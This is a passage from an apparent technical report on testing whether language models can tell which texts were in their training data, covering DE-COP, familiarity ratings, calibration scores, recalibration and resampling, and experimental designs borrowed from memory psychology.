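| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) | 0.50 (0.48–0.51) |

Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books, and that the company's use of such material had grown since GPT-3.5 Turbo. They note that all of the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but also that users might have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT.

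The intervals are wide because the sample is smaller than it looks. For GPT-4o, the study left out books from 2023, the year of the cutoff, which reduced the sample from 34 books to 26, and it used two of those only for calibration. According to the list of titles and dates, that leaves 19 books from before 2023 and five from after it. One unusual book among those five could change the result a great deal.

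The comparison of public and paywalled text is weaker still. GPT-4o scored higher on the paywalled text, but the intervals for the two scores overlap so much that there may be no real difference. If there is one, it is unexpected, because free text is easier to collect and more likely to appear in several places, so a model should know it at least as well. Rosenblat and colleagues suggest that the public parts are harder to remember because many are chapter openings, which are more formulaic.

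GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, so if changes in language over time had produced GPT-4o's score, Mini should have scored well too. It did not, which is reasonable evidence against this explanation, but Mini may be worse at detecting such changes, and it is certainly worse at the basic task. On books published after the cutoff, GPT-4o picked the original 78 percent of the time and Mini 57 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked it 31 percent of the time on books it had not seen.

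GPT-4o could not have memorised the books on which it scored 78 percent, so it must have been telling human prose from machine paraphrase. As models get better at this, the method becomes less useful because memory has less room to raise the score. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that once the score on unseen text passes 96 percent, the difference between seen and unseen text could become undetectable for single paragraphs.

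### Familiarity Ranking

Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, which compared several methods that need only a model's written answers. They tested six models on two sets of passages, each passage about 500 characters long. The first set had about 100 passages from research papers posted in late 2020 and about 100 from papers posted between November 2024 and April 2025. The second had about 400 passages from some 200 Wikipedia articles, half from the December 2020 versions and half from the April 2025 versions.

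Janicki and colleagues assumed that the models had trained on the older passages and not the newer ones. They had no training records to confirm this. The assumption is especially doubtful for Wikipedia, because a passage in the 2025 version of an article may have been there unchanged for years.

Besides DE-COP, they tried a new method called Familiarity Ranking. They give the model the title of a paper and three passages in random order: one from the paper, a paraphrase of that passage, and a random one from elsewhere in the dataset. The model ranks them by how likely they are to appear in the "well-known paper" with that title. The original counts as seen only if the model ranks it first, the paraphrase second and the random passage last. The table shows the results for research papers.

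| Model | DE-COP: hits | DE-COP: false alarms | Ranking: hits | Ranking: false alarms | Ranking: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.224 | 0.260 | 0.204 | 0.229 | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.245 | 0.406 | 0.367 | 0.385 | 0.491 |
| GPT-4o | 0.745 | 0.688 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.568 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.918 | 0.823 | 0.469 | 0.344 | 0.563 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.245 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.229 | 0.472 |
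| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 0.418 | 0.427 | 0.496 |

The DE-COP figures for Llama are missing because about a fifth of its answers were unusable. GPT-4o's AUC of 0.568 was the highest of the 46 in the main comparison, which also included tests of recall. With only about 100 passages in each group, the highest of 46 could easily reach 0.568 by chance. On Wikipedia, Familiarity Ranking scored between 0.493 and 0.531.

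Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the problem most clearly. With DE-COP, it picked the original for 92 percent of the older papers, but also for 82 percent of papers written after its training data ended, so the higher figure is weak evidence of memory. Janicki and colleagues attribute the result on the newer papers to reasoning and generalisation. A preference for human prose over paraphrase, as in the O'Reilly study, would also explain it.

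In the ranking task, a model that always spotted the random passage but couldn't tell the original from the paraphrase would get the order right half the time. No model got above 47 percent on research papers. The models were worse at telling the original from this task's single paraphrase than DE-COP would suggest, perhaps partly because the question asks what is likely to appear in the paper rather than for the exact wording. The question also doesn't mention training data.

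### Ratings from 0 to 10

Janicki and colleagues also had five of the models score each passage from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to appear in the named paper, without repeating a score. They did this with the same three kinds of passage, and again with one original, two paraphrases and two random passages. They measured accuracy by whether the model put the passages in the right relative order.

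With three passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 74 percent accurate on the older papers and 76 percent on the newer ones, while GPT-4o was 68 and 74 percent accurate. The other models also did about equally well on both groups. Originals and paraphrases typically scored between 8 and 10, and random passages between 0 and 3, whether or not the model could have seen the paper.

The models were judging how well each passage fitted the title. A paragraph about exploding stars is clearly a better match for a paper about a supernova than a paragraph about software engineering. Accuracy rose when there were five passages, probably because the second random passage was also easy to rule out. The scale let the models express degrees of confidence, but the way the question was asked led them to rate how well the subject matched.

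The scoring then discarded most of the detail in the ratings. Suppose a model gives one paper's original text a 10, its paraphrase a 5 and a random passage a 1, and gives 9, 8 and 2 for another paper. Both papers count as seen because the order is perfect in each case, although the model rated the original much further above the paraphrase for the first paper. If it gives a third paper's original an 8 and its paraphrase a 9, that paper counts as unseen, just as it would if the model had ranked the random passage first.

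A better score would be the original's rating minus the paraphrase's, which is 5, 1 and −1 in these examples. Both versions fit the title equally well, so subtracting removes most of the effect of fit. The tester could then compare the scores of seen and unseen papers at every cutoff. Janicki and colleagues did not report these scores. Their results show that perfect orderings failed to identify training data, but the ratings may still have contained weaker evidence of it.

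### Why the two studies disagree

The O'Reilly study found an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o on paywalled books, and Janicki and colleagues found 0.529 for the same model when they used DE-COP on research papers. Most of the gap probably comes from averaging, because the O'Reilly study averaged scores across each book's paragraphs and Janicki and colleagues judged each paper by a single passage. When the O'Reilly study scored paragraphs individually, its AUC fell to 0.64.

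In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) adapted DE-COP to judge 600 book excerpts one at a time with GPT-3.5, leaving out the title. The adapted method flagged 63 percent of the excerpts they treated as seen, but only 58 percent of its flags were correct. Flagging every excerpt would have been right 51.5 percent of the time. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 48 percent, so even for popular books, the result for a single passage is weak evidence of whether the model was trained on it.

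Averaging over a book's paragraphs helps less than it would if the paragraphs were independent. A paragraph-level AUC of 0.64 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. Averaging 100 independent paragraphs would raise d′ tenfold, to about 5, and separate the books almost perfectly. The actual book-level AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a d′ of only about 1.3, so books must differ in ways that averaging doesn't remove. Some authors' prose may be easier to tell from a paraphrase, and some of the earlier books may never have been in the training data.

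Janicki and colleagues suggest repetition as another explanation, since popular books appear on many websites and models memorize repeated text better. This fits the results of Duarte and colleagues, where Mixtral's AUC was 0.968 for books but 0.736 for research papers, and LLaMA-2 70B showed a similar drop. But the books and papers differ in many other ways, and neither study counted copies. Repetition is also a weaker explanation for technical books behind a paywall than for bestsellers.

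Differences in date could have raised the O'Reilly score, and GPT-4o Mini is only a partial check on that. The research papers are some evidence against a date effect, since DE-COP separated the two groups poorly even though they were about four years apart. If older prose were generally easier to tell from its paraphrases, that gap should have made the groups easier to separate.

Nobody has tested the effect of passage choice. Janicki and colleagues avoided introductions and preferred results, methods and discussion, whose content is less likely to appear elsewhere. Rosenblat and colleagues used nearly every paragraph. Running DE-COP on both kinds of text with the same model, paraphraser and number of passages per document could settle much of the question.

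### Newer models

The newest models in these studies date from 2024, and there seems to be no published replication of DE-COP or Familiarity Ranking on a model released in 2026. Work on more recent models has mostly used methods that don't ask the model to choose between versions of a text. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) tested GPT-5-Chat, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash by repeatedly asking for the next word of a text and measuring how close the answers came to the real word. It separated seen from unseen text by date, using Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 as seen text and events from 2025 as unseen text. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) covers the same three models, also without asking them to choose between versions.

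Repeating DE-COP on a stronger model might show only that the model picks almost all the originals, whether or not it had seen them. The paraphrase pairs from Wei and colleagues would avoid this problem, because their models trained on a randomly chosen version of each pair. Once those models could answer questions, a tester could show them both versions and ask which one they had seen. A model that remembered neither version would be right half the time on average, however good it was at judging prose, so the tester wouldn't need publication dates or a separate set of unseen books.

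## Scoring the reports and turning them into probabilities

Suppose a publisher shows a model one of its books and the model answers with a 6, "sure I have seen it". The probability that the book was in the training data depends on how often the model gives a 6 to texts it has seen and to texts it hasn't, and on what share of the publisher's books it has seen. The 400 invented ratings used earlier are enough to show the calculation.

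### From a rating to a probability

In that example, the model gave a 6 to 50 of the 200 seen texts and to 10 of the 200 unseen ones. A 6 is five times as common for seen texts, so its likelihood ratio is 5. The base rate is the share of seen texts in the collection that the tester is judging. To combine the two, the tester turns the base rate into odds and multiplies:

odds after the rating = likelihood ratio × base rate / (1 − base rate)

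At a base rate of 50 percent, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a report of 6 raises them to 5 to 1, or 83 percent. If a tenth of the collection was in the training data, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a report of 6 raises them to 5 to 9, or 36 percent.

| Rating | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "seen", base rate 50% | Probability of "seen", base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 83% | 36% |
| 5 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
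| 4 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 38% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 29% | 4% |

The labels on the scale are a poor guide to these numbers. A rating of 4 is equally common for seen and unseen texts, so it carries no information. At a base rate of 50 percent, more than a quarter of the texts rated 1 ("sure I have not") were in the training data.

Outsiders rarely know the base rate, but they can sometimes estimate it from the answers. With ratings of 4 and above counted as "seen", the model's hit rate is 0.60 and its false-alarm rate is 0.30. If 330 of 1,000 library books count as "seen", the estimated base rate is (0.33 − 0.30)/(0.60 − 0.30), or 10 percent. Chance alone could move that estimate by about 10 points either way. A more serious weakness is that the method assumes the two rates are the same for the library's books as for the test set.

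### Scoring stated probabilities

Suppose the tester reads the six ratings as stated probabilities of 95, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 5 percent that the text was seen. The Brier score of one answer is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a seen text and 0 for an unseen one. The log score is −ln(*p*) for a seen text and −ln(1 − *p*) for an unseen one. The tester averages either score over all the texts, and a lower average is better.

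Both scores are proper, which means that respondents get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, give the general definition. For the Brier score it is easy to check. If a respondent believes *p* and states *x*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term depends on *x*, and it is smallest when *x* = *p*. If a respondent's probability is 70 percent, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent. Scoring by the plain distance between *x* and *y* would instead favor the overconfident report, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent.

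To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the tester groups the answers by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between that probability and the share of texts that were in the training data, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the answers can be any number from 0 to 100, the tester has to put them into bins first, and the result depends on the choice of bins.

| Answers to the 400 texts | AUC | Brier | Log | ECE |
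|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated (95 to 5 percent) | 0.70 | 0.239 | 0.716 | 0.134 |
| Recalibrated (83 to 29 percent) | 0.70 | 0.217 | 0.624 | 0 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 |

The model in the first row ranks texts moderately well but gives the wrong probabilities, and the model in the last row is perfectly calibrated but useless. A report needs both AUC and ECE because AUC doesn't distinguish the first two rows and ECE doesn't distinguish the last two.

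The model's own numbers score worse than always answering 50 percent under the log score, but better under the Brier score. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Its penalty for a wrong 95 percent is 4.3 times its penalty for a 50 percent answer, compared with 3.6 times under the Brier score, and its penalty for a wrong 100 percent is infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues show a set of solar-flare forecasts with an infinite log score but a better Brier score than one of its rivals. A tester who lets a model answer 0 or 100 percent should decide beforehand how to treat those answers, for example by reading them as 0.5 and 99.5 percent.

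A single Brier score doesn't show whether the answers are poorly calibrated or poor at telling the two groups apart. *Probability calibration*, in the manual for the software library scikit-learn, warns that a model with a lower score may be worse calibrated but better at telling the groups apart. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the labels. For the stated answers this gives 0.022 − 0.033 + 0.250 = 0.239. Recalibration can remove the 0.022 of miscalibration, but increasing the 0.033 of discrimination requires better evidence.

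### How to get a low calibration error without knowing anything

The last row of the table is the simplest way to cheat at ECE. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that it can even score better than reporting the true probabilities. In their example, the true probabilities of many events lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each one exactly never states the same number twice, so every group contains one event. Since that event either happens or doesn't, the gap between forecast and outcome is at least a third. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time gets an error close to zero. Hartline, Hu and Wu also prove that under every earlier calibration measure, replacing all the forecasts with their average never raises the error. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) makes the related point that such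 a measure can favour a less informative forecaster merely for using coarser numbers.

A forecaster can also offset past errors in its calibration score by making forecasts it knows are wrong. Suppose it gives a 50 percent chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses, and 60 land heads. If it then gives a 50 percent chance to each of 20 events that are certain not to happen, 60 of the 120 events will have happened, and its forecasts will be perfectly calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) gives a formal version of this trick, which reduces the forecaster's expected calibration error (ECE) to exactly zero.

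A model answering one text per conversation can't keep such a record, but a tester can introduce the same bias by accident. A tester who tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the lowest ECE may pick one that makes the model give nearly the same number for every text. Choosing by Brier or log score avoids this. Hartline and colleagues offer a calibration measure that rewards honesty. It splits the answers into two groups at a random cutoff, squares the difference between the summed probabilities and the number of seen texts in each group, and averages over cutoffs.

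Cacioli reports a real case where ECE and sensitivity seem to disagree, again for factual questions. At temperature 1, Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.089 and a d_a of 1.39, while Mistral had an ECE of 0.112 and a d_a of 1.97. Cacioli concludes that Mistral is the better discriminator despite its worse ECE. But Mistral's AUC was lower, at 0.713 against 0.773, and its d_a fell to about 1.5 when Cacioli grouped the evidence differently. It isn't clear from these figures which model discriminates better, which is a good reason to publish the counts behind fitted values such as d_a.

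### Recalibrating on held-out texts

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with one estimated from labelled texts. The tester fits this mapping on one set of texts and scores it on another. The recalibrated row in the table above used the same 400 texts for both steps, so its score of 0.217 is slightly too good. The expected score on new texts of the same kind is about 0.224.

Binning is the simplest method. The tester groups answers with similar stated probabilities and replaces those probabilities with the share of the group's texts that the model had seen, which is how 95 percent became 83. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical recipe, requires at least ten items per bin. That is very few, because a share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 16 points with ten texts, compared with 5 points with 100.

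Isotonic regression starts from the data in the same way but keeps the resulting probability from falling as the stated probability rises. If 50 percent of texts rated 3 and 45 percent of texts rated 4 had been seen, it would merge the two groups and give both about 48 percent. In the 400-text example, the shares already rise with every rating, so isotonic regression gives the same answers as binning. Merging groups creates ties, which can change the AUC slightly, according to scikit-learn.

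Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers:

log-odds(recalibrated) = *a* × log-odds(stated) + *b*

For the 400 texts, the best-fitting values are about 0.42 for *a* and 0.07 for *b*. A value of *a* below 1 pulls every answer towards the middle, which corrects for an overconfident model. The six probabilities become 78, 66, 56, 47, 38 and 24 percent, and the Brier score is 0.219, nearly as good as when the six shares are estimated separately. The curve is about five points too low at both ends. That could be chance, but the same misfit would appear if the evidence were more spread out for seen texts than for unseen ones. The logistic method works best when the two spreads are equal, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

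For ordinary classifiers, it is fairly well established how much data each method needs. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, recalibrated nine kinds of classifier on eight problems, using between 32 and 8,192 labelled cases. The logistic method did better on small sets, up to a limit that fell between 200 and 1,000 cases. From 1,000 cases upwards, isotonic regression was always as good or better. With small samples, either method could worsen the results of classifiers that were already well calibrated. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth curves beat binning. Their experiments used tabular and image data, so nobody has checked this for familiarity reports, but a model that uses only five or six different numbers gives flexible methods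 few distinct scores to fit. A tester who has 1,200 labelled passages and fits on half of them should probably start with the logistic method.

### When the mapping stops working

A change in the base rate causes the largest errors and is the easiest to correct. A mapping fitted on a test set in which half the texts were in the training data will turn a 6 into 83 percent in a collection where the right figure is 36. If the likelihood ratios still hold, the tester can correct the mapping by adding the change in the base rate's log-odds to *b*. Going from 50 to 10 percent lowers *b* by 2.2. This correction is exact only if the curve takes log-odds as its input. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that the common version of Platt scaling, which fits the curve to raw probabilities, can't properly correct even a perfect model trained on examples with an altered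 base rate.

Other changes alter the likelihood ratios, and no formula can correct for that. Suppose a new version of the model gives a 6 to every text that used to get a 5 or a 6. Its scores carry slightly less information, and a 6 now has a likelihood ratio of 3, so at a base rate of 50 percent it implies a 75 percent probability that the text was in the training data. Rewording the prompt can have the same effect. A mapping fitted on novels may be wrong for legal notices, because the model may find the two kinds of text familiar for different reasons. A test set full of passages that appeared 64 times in training will make the likelihood ratio for a 6 too high for a text that appeared once.

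The tester can't tell from the answers alone whether an existing mapping from ratings to probabilities holds for a new collection of texts. It helps to test the mapping first on a small set of texts from that collection, labelled by whether they were in the training data. If no such labels exist, the tester should publish the ratings without probabilities.

### Accusations need very few false alarms

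A company that removes suspect questions from an exam can tolerate many false alarms, since it only loses some good questions. Many false alarms are unacceptable when someone accuses a developer of using a book without permission, so the relevant measure is the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1 percent.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) made the case for this measure with an image classifier trained on half of a public dataset. A simple attack labels an image "seen" when the classifier's loss on it is low. With equal numbers of seen and unseen images, it was right 60 percent of the time. But of the 1 percent of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates as most likely to be seen, only 48 percent were training images. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it found no training images. All its accuracy came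 from identifying unseen images, since the 1 percent of images with the highest losses were all unseen.

AUC does not show this because it averages over the whole curve, and more than half of the area comes from false-alarm rates above 50 percent. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies one training example in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, but for those few examples it provides far better evidence than the 60 percent attack. *ImpMIA* (2025) later found a published attack that has a competitive AUC but fails at low false-alarm rates.

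In the 400-text example, the strictest cutoff the six-point scale allows, counting only ratings of 6, gives a hit rate of 25 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Anyone planning an accusation therefore needs a finer measure, such as the probability the model assigns to "yes", and many more unseen texts. If a model makes no false alarms on 200 unseen texts, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 unseen texts with no false alarms.

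Even then, the base rate matters. Suppose a method has a hit rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 50. When it labels a text as seen, the label is right 85 percent of the time if a tenth of the texts were in the training data, but only 34 percent of the time if one in a hundred were. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects to measuring hit rates at a low false-alarm rate for this reason, since seen texts are often a small part of all the texts one might ask about. Carlini and colleagues prefer hit and false-alarm rates because these don't depend on the base rate, which is often unknown. Reporting the two rates and then a few plausible base rates addresses both concerns, but not the objection of Zhang and colleagues that an average false-alarm rate may be wrong for one unusual book.

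For some purposes a miss is worse than a false alarm. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a copyright owner who wants to find every work a developer may have used. The useful figure is then the share of unseen texts the method can rule out while missing few seen ones. In the 400-text example, ruling out only the texts rated 1 correctly excludes 25 percent of the unseen texts and misses 10 percent of the seen ones.

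### Resampling documents

A test with 400 passages may contain far fewer than 400 independent pieces of evidence. If the passages come from 20 books, those from one book share an author, a style, a level of fame and probably a history of copying, so when the model overrates one, it tends to overrate the others.

The usual way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap. The tester draws documents at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, including all of a document's passages each time it is drawn. The tester then computes the AUC, Brier score or hit rate for this new set, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. In a matched design, the tester should draw whole pairs. Similarly, Berta and colleagues resample whole datasets in three of their four tabular benchmarks,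 which keeps the results of different models on the same data together.

Resampling passages instead of books makes the interval too narrow. If ratings within a book have a correlation of 0.3 and each of 20 books supplies 20 passages, the 400 passages carry about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the interval should be about 2.6 times as wide as the passage-level calculation suggests. In the O'Reilly study, resampling paragraphs gave GPT-4o a far narrower interval on paywalled text than resampling books did, about as narrow as if the paragraphs were independent. The book-level interval is the better guide to how the method would do on other books, but it is still not very reliable, because the bootstrap can only resample the few unseen books in the sample.

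The same rule applies to held-out sets. If you fit the mapping on some passages from a novel and score it on others from the same novel, the mapping will look better than it is.

### Pooling passages from one work

Most people want to know whether a model has seen a book, not just one passage, and a tester can ask about many passages from it. In principle, combining the ratings gives much stronger evidence than a single rating does. Suppose ten passages each get a 5, and each 5 has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ratings are independent, the ratios multiply to 1,024, which raises the probability that the model has seen the book from a base rate of 10 percent to 99 percent.

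But the ten ratings may all have the same cause, such as a prose style that the model associates with well-known novels. In that case, the other nine add no evidence and the probability is still 18 percent. Multiplying the likelihood ratios anyway can turn a weak suspicion into near-certainty.

The middle cases are more realistic. If *m* passages each have a sensitivity of d′ and the evidence within a book has a correlation of *r*, the average over the passages has a sensitivity of

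d′ × √(*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*))

In the O'Reilly study, averaging over paragraphs raised d′ only from about 0.5 to about 1.3. A correlation of 0.15 between paragraphs from the same book would explain this. With that correlation, d′ would be 1.03 for ten paragraphs and 1.26 for a hundred, and it could never exceed 1.29. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore ask about ten passages from each of many books rather than a hundred from each of a few.

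The safe way to pool passage ratings is to compute one score per book, such as the average rating. The tester then estimates likelihood ratios for that score from books labelled as seen or unseen, rather than multiplying the ratios for individual passages. This requires many labelled books, and getting them is often the main obstacle.

An average can also miss partial exposure. If only a book's first chapter was on the web, low ratings for the other chapters can hide a high rating for that one. Using the highest rating instead would catch it, but if an unseen passage has a 5 percent chance of being rated 6, an unseen book with 20 independent passages has a 64 percent chance of at least one such false alarm. The tester has to choose the scoring rule before looking at the results and apply it with the same number of passages to every book.

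### Meta-d′

Psychologists also study how consistently people are more confident when their judgments are right than when they are wrong. For example, a person might say "old" or "new" and then rate their confidence in that answer.

The simplest measure counts high confidence in a correct judgment as a hit and high confidence in a wrong one as a false alarm, then computes d′ from the two rates. Park, Meyerson and colleagues used it for trivia questions in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026). They asked each model the questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether it knew the answers. Whether Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know an answer matched whether it answered correctly on 90.7 percent of questions, the highest rate of three commercial models. But it answered 92.7 percent of the questions correctly, so its claims would have matched more often if it had always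 said "yes". Its d′ was 0.68, the lowest of the three, while GPT 5.2 had 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.95.

This second-level d′ also rises when the original judgments are easier, which makes it hard to compare models that differ in skill. Meta-d′, from Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, corrects for this. It is the sensitivity a respondent would need in the original task to produce the observed confidence ratings, if those ratings used all the evidence behind the judgments. Someone with a d′ of 1.0 and a meta-d′ of 0.5 loses half their sensitivity when turning evidence into confidence.

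Meta-d′ adds almost nothing for a single familiarity rating, because the rating is both the judgment and the confidence. In the 400-text example, the counts already show that the model's "seen" judgments are right 50, 67 and 83 percent of the time as the rating rises from 4 to 6, and its "unseen" judgments are right 57, 63 and 71 percent of the time as the rating falls from 3 to 1. Meta-d′ becomes useful if the model first answers yes or no and then rates how likely that answer is to be right. A low ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would show that the confidence ratings don't reflect some of the evidence in the yes-or-no answers. But for texts that appeared once in training, d′ may be so close to zero that the ratio is meaningless.

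### What to report

A reader can check a result, and reuse it for another collection, if the report states:

- the rule for counting a text as seen, the source of the labels, and the numbers of seen and unseen documents and of passages per document;
- the model version, the date, the exact prompt and answer format, and the number of refusals in each group;
- the count of seen and unseen texts at every rating, and the AUC beside that of a blind baseline;
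- the Brier or log score before and after recalibration, beside the score for always stating the base rate, with the mapping and the texts used to fit it;
- the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate chosen in advance, with the number of unseen documents behind it;
- intervals from resampling documents, and the rule for pooling passages, if any;
- the base rate behind every stated probability, with the result for at least one other plausible base rate.

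## Telling memory from inference

Inference is the main alternative to memory as an explanation for a correct familiarity report. The model may work out the answer from a text's age, fame, style or source, as an outsider could.

In the invented test set below, the model was trained on 80 of 100 famous texts and 20 of 100 obscure ones. It answers "yes" to 90 percent of the famous texts and 10 percent of the obscure ones, whether or not it was trained on them.

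| Texts | Seen | Unseen | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Obscure | 20 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.29 |

The answers don't separate seen from unseen texts at all among the famous texts alone or the obscure ones alone, so the d′ of 1.29 over the whole set is not good evidence of memory.

### When a guess is good enough

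The model's "yes" is still useful to someone who can't tell which texts are famous, because it raises the probability of exposure from 50 to 74 percent. A librarian with a box of scans in a language nobody on the staff reads is in roughly this position. The model may be able to identify a work and estimate how widely it has circulated, and the 74 percent figure will be sound if fame predicts exposure as well for the scans as it did for the test set.

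Someone who already knows that a text is famous learns nothing from an answer the model inferred from that fame. The probability that the text was in the training data is 80 percent before asking and stays at 80 percent whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Combining such an answer with a prior based on the same cue, as Source Library may have done with publishing history, counts the same evidence twice.

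Inference is least useful for exceptions, which are often the subject of disputes. A model that judges by fame will answer "yes" for a famous novelist's books even if the developer removed them from the training data, and "no" for an obscure manual even if the developer included a pirated copy. A rights holder or an examiner looking for leaked questions needs a report that depends on whether that particular text was in the training data.

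### Ease mistaken for memory

People also confuse memory with other things, and psychologists have designed experiments that provoke the confusion. Tests for models can copy their logic.

People read a word more easily when they have seen it recently, so ease of reading, which psychologists call fluency, is a reasonable sign of memory. But a word can also be easy to read for other reasons. In 1989 the psychologists Jacoby and Whitehouse showed people a context word just before each word in a recognition test. When the context word appeared briefly and matched the test word, people more often called an unstudied word "old". When it appeared for longer, a match made them less likely to say "old", whether or not they had studied the word. A natural explanation is that people who had clearly seen the context word knew why the test word was easy to read, and discounted the ease.

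Jacoby and Whitehouse took the effect of briefly shown words as evidence of unconscious perception. Bernstein and Welch, in *Awareness, False Recognition, and the Jacoby-Whitehouse Effect*, reproduced both results but disputed that interpretation. Even at the short duration, their participants did far better than chance at judging how the context word related to the test word. The illusion can therefore occur even when people notice its cause.

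A standard language model does the same amount of computation for an easy word as for a hard one, so the closest equivalent to ease of processing is predictability. To test whether a model mistakes predictability for a sign of exposure, a tester can place summaries above passages the model has never seen. Half the passages get their own summary, which makes their words more predictable, and half get another passage's summary. If the matching summaries raise the familiarity ratings, the model is making this mistake. The tester can then add a note that the summary was put there to make the passage easier to predict, and see whether the ratings fall.

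### Famous overnight

Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Becoming Famous Overnight*, made the name Sebastian Weisdorf seem famous. Students read aloud 40 names, 20 of them once and 20 four times. The experimenters told them that none of these names belonged to anyone famous. The students then judged whether each of 120 names was famous: the 40 they had read, 20 new names of unknown people, and 60 names of people with some fame, such as Roger Bannister.

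Students who took the test immediately did not mistake the names they had read for famous ones. Students who took it 24 hours later were more likely to mistake a name for a famous one if they had read it. Each group had only 12 students, but the design is unusually good at ruling out other explanations. Anyone who remembered reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" on the list would know that he was not famous, so memory of the list could only have lowered the error rate. The increase must have come from names that still seemed familiar after students had forgotten reading them.

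In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) used the effect to study familiarity and recollection separately. Dividing people's attention while they read the names made them much worse at recognising the names later.

A model may make the same mistake when it knows of a work but has never seen its text, as with the paywalled article described at the start. The corresponding test uses works that exist only as unpublished manuscripts. The tester fine-tunes a model on sentences that name some of these works and state that their text is not available anywhere, then asks whether the text of each work was in its training data. A model that recalls the relevant sentence should answer "no". If it answers "yes" more often for the named works than for similar works the sentences did not name, the titles have become familiar but the model does not recall why. In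 place of the 24-hour delay, the tester trains the model further on other text and asks again.

### Lists that create false memories

In 1959 James Deese read lists of 12 words to 50 undergraduates. The words on each list were all associated with one missing word. A list might include "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" but not "sleep". When the students recalled the lists, they produced the missing word up to 44 percent of the time, depending on the list.

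Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in 1995, using the six of Deese's lists that had worked best. Their students recalled the missing word 40 percent of the time. In a second experiment using the remember/know procedure, people said "remember" for 72 percent of the missing words they claimed to recognise. Later research found that warning people about the effect reduced false memories if the warning came before they heard the lists, but not if it came just before recall.

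For a model, the equivalent of the missing word is a text left out of training when others on the same subject were included. A tester could collect 12 newspaper articles about each of 100 events, then fine-tune the model on 11 randomly chosen articles for each of 50 events and on none for the other 50. If the model rates the left-out articles as more familiar than articles about the other 50 events, training on related articles has created a false memory.

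This is a serious possibility, because in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, research papers left out of training apparently gained more from similar papers than documents gained on average from being included once. A warning in the prompt may not help much either, because it comes after training, and warnings given after the lists did not help people.

### Where a memory came from

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye studied how people distinguish what they have perceived from what they have only imagined, an ability called reality monitoring. In a typical experiment, people read some word pairs and complete others themselves, then later say where each word came from. On Johnson and Raye's account, a memory of something perceived has more sensory detail and context, while a memory of something imagined has more traces of the mental work that produced it. People use these differences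 to judge the source, and they make mistakes when the differences are small. With word pairs, they tend to think they read words they had imagined.

A model may have learned about a work from its text or from a description. To test whether the model's reports distinguish the two, a tester can divide 400 little-known works at random into four groups and fine-tune the model on the text of the works in the first group, summaries of those in the second, both for the third and neither for the fourth. The tester then asks the model which of the four applies to each work. If it often reports having seen the text when it was trained only on the summary, its reports about exposure are unreliable, even if it almost never reports familiarity with works in the fourth group.

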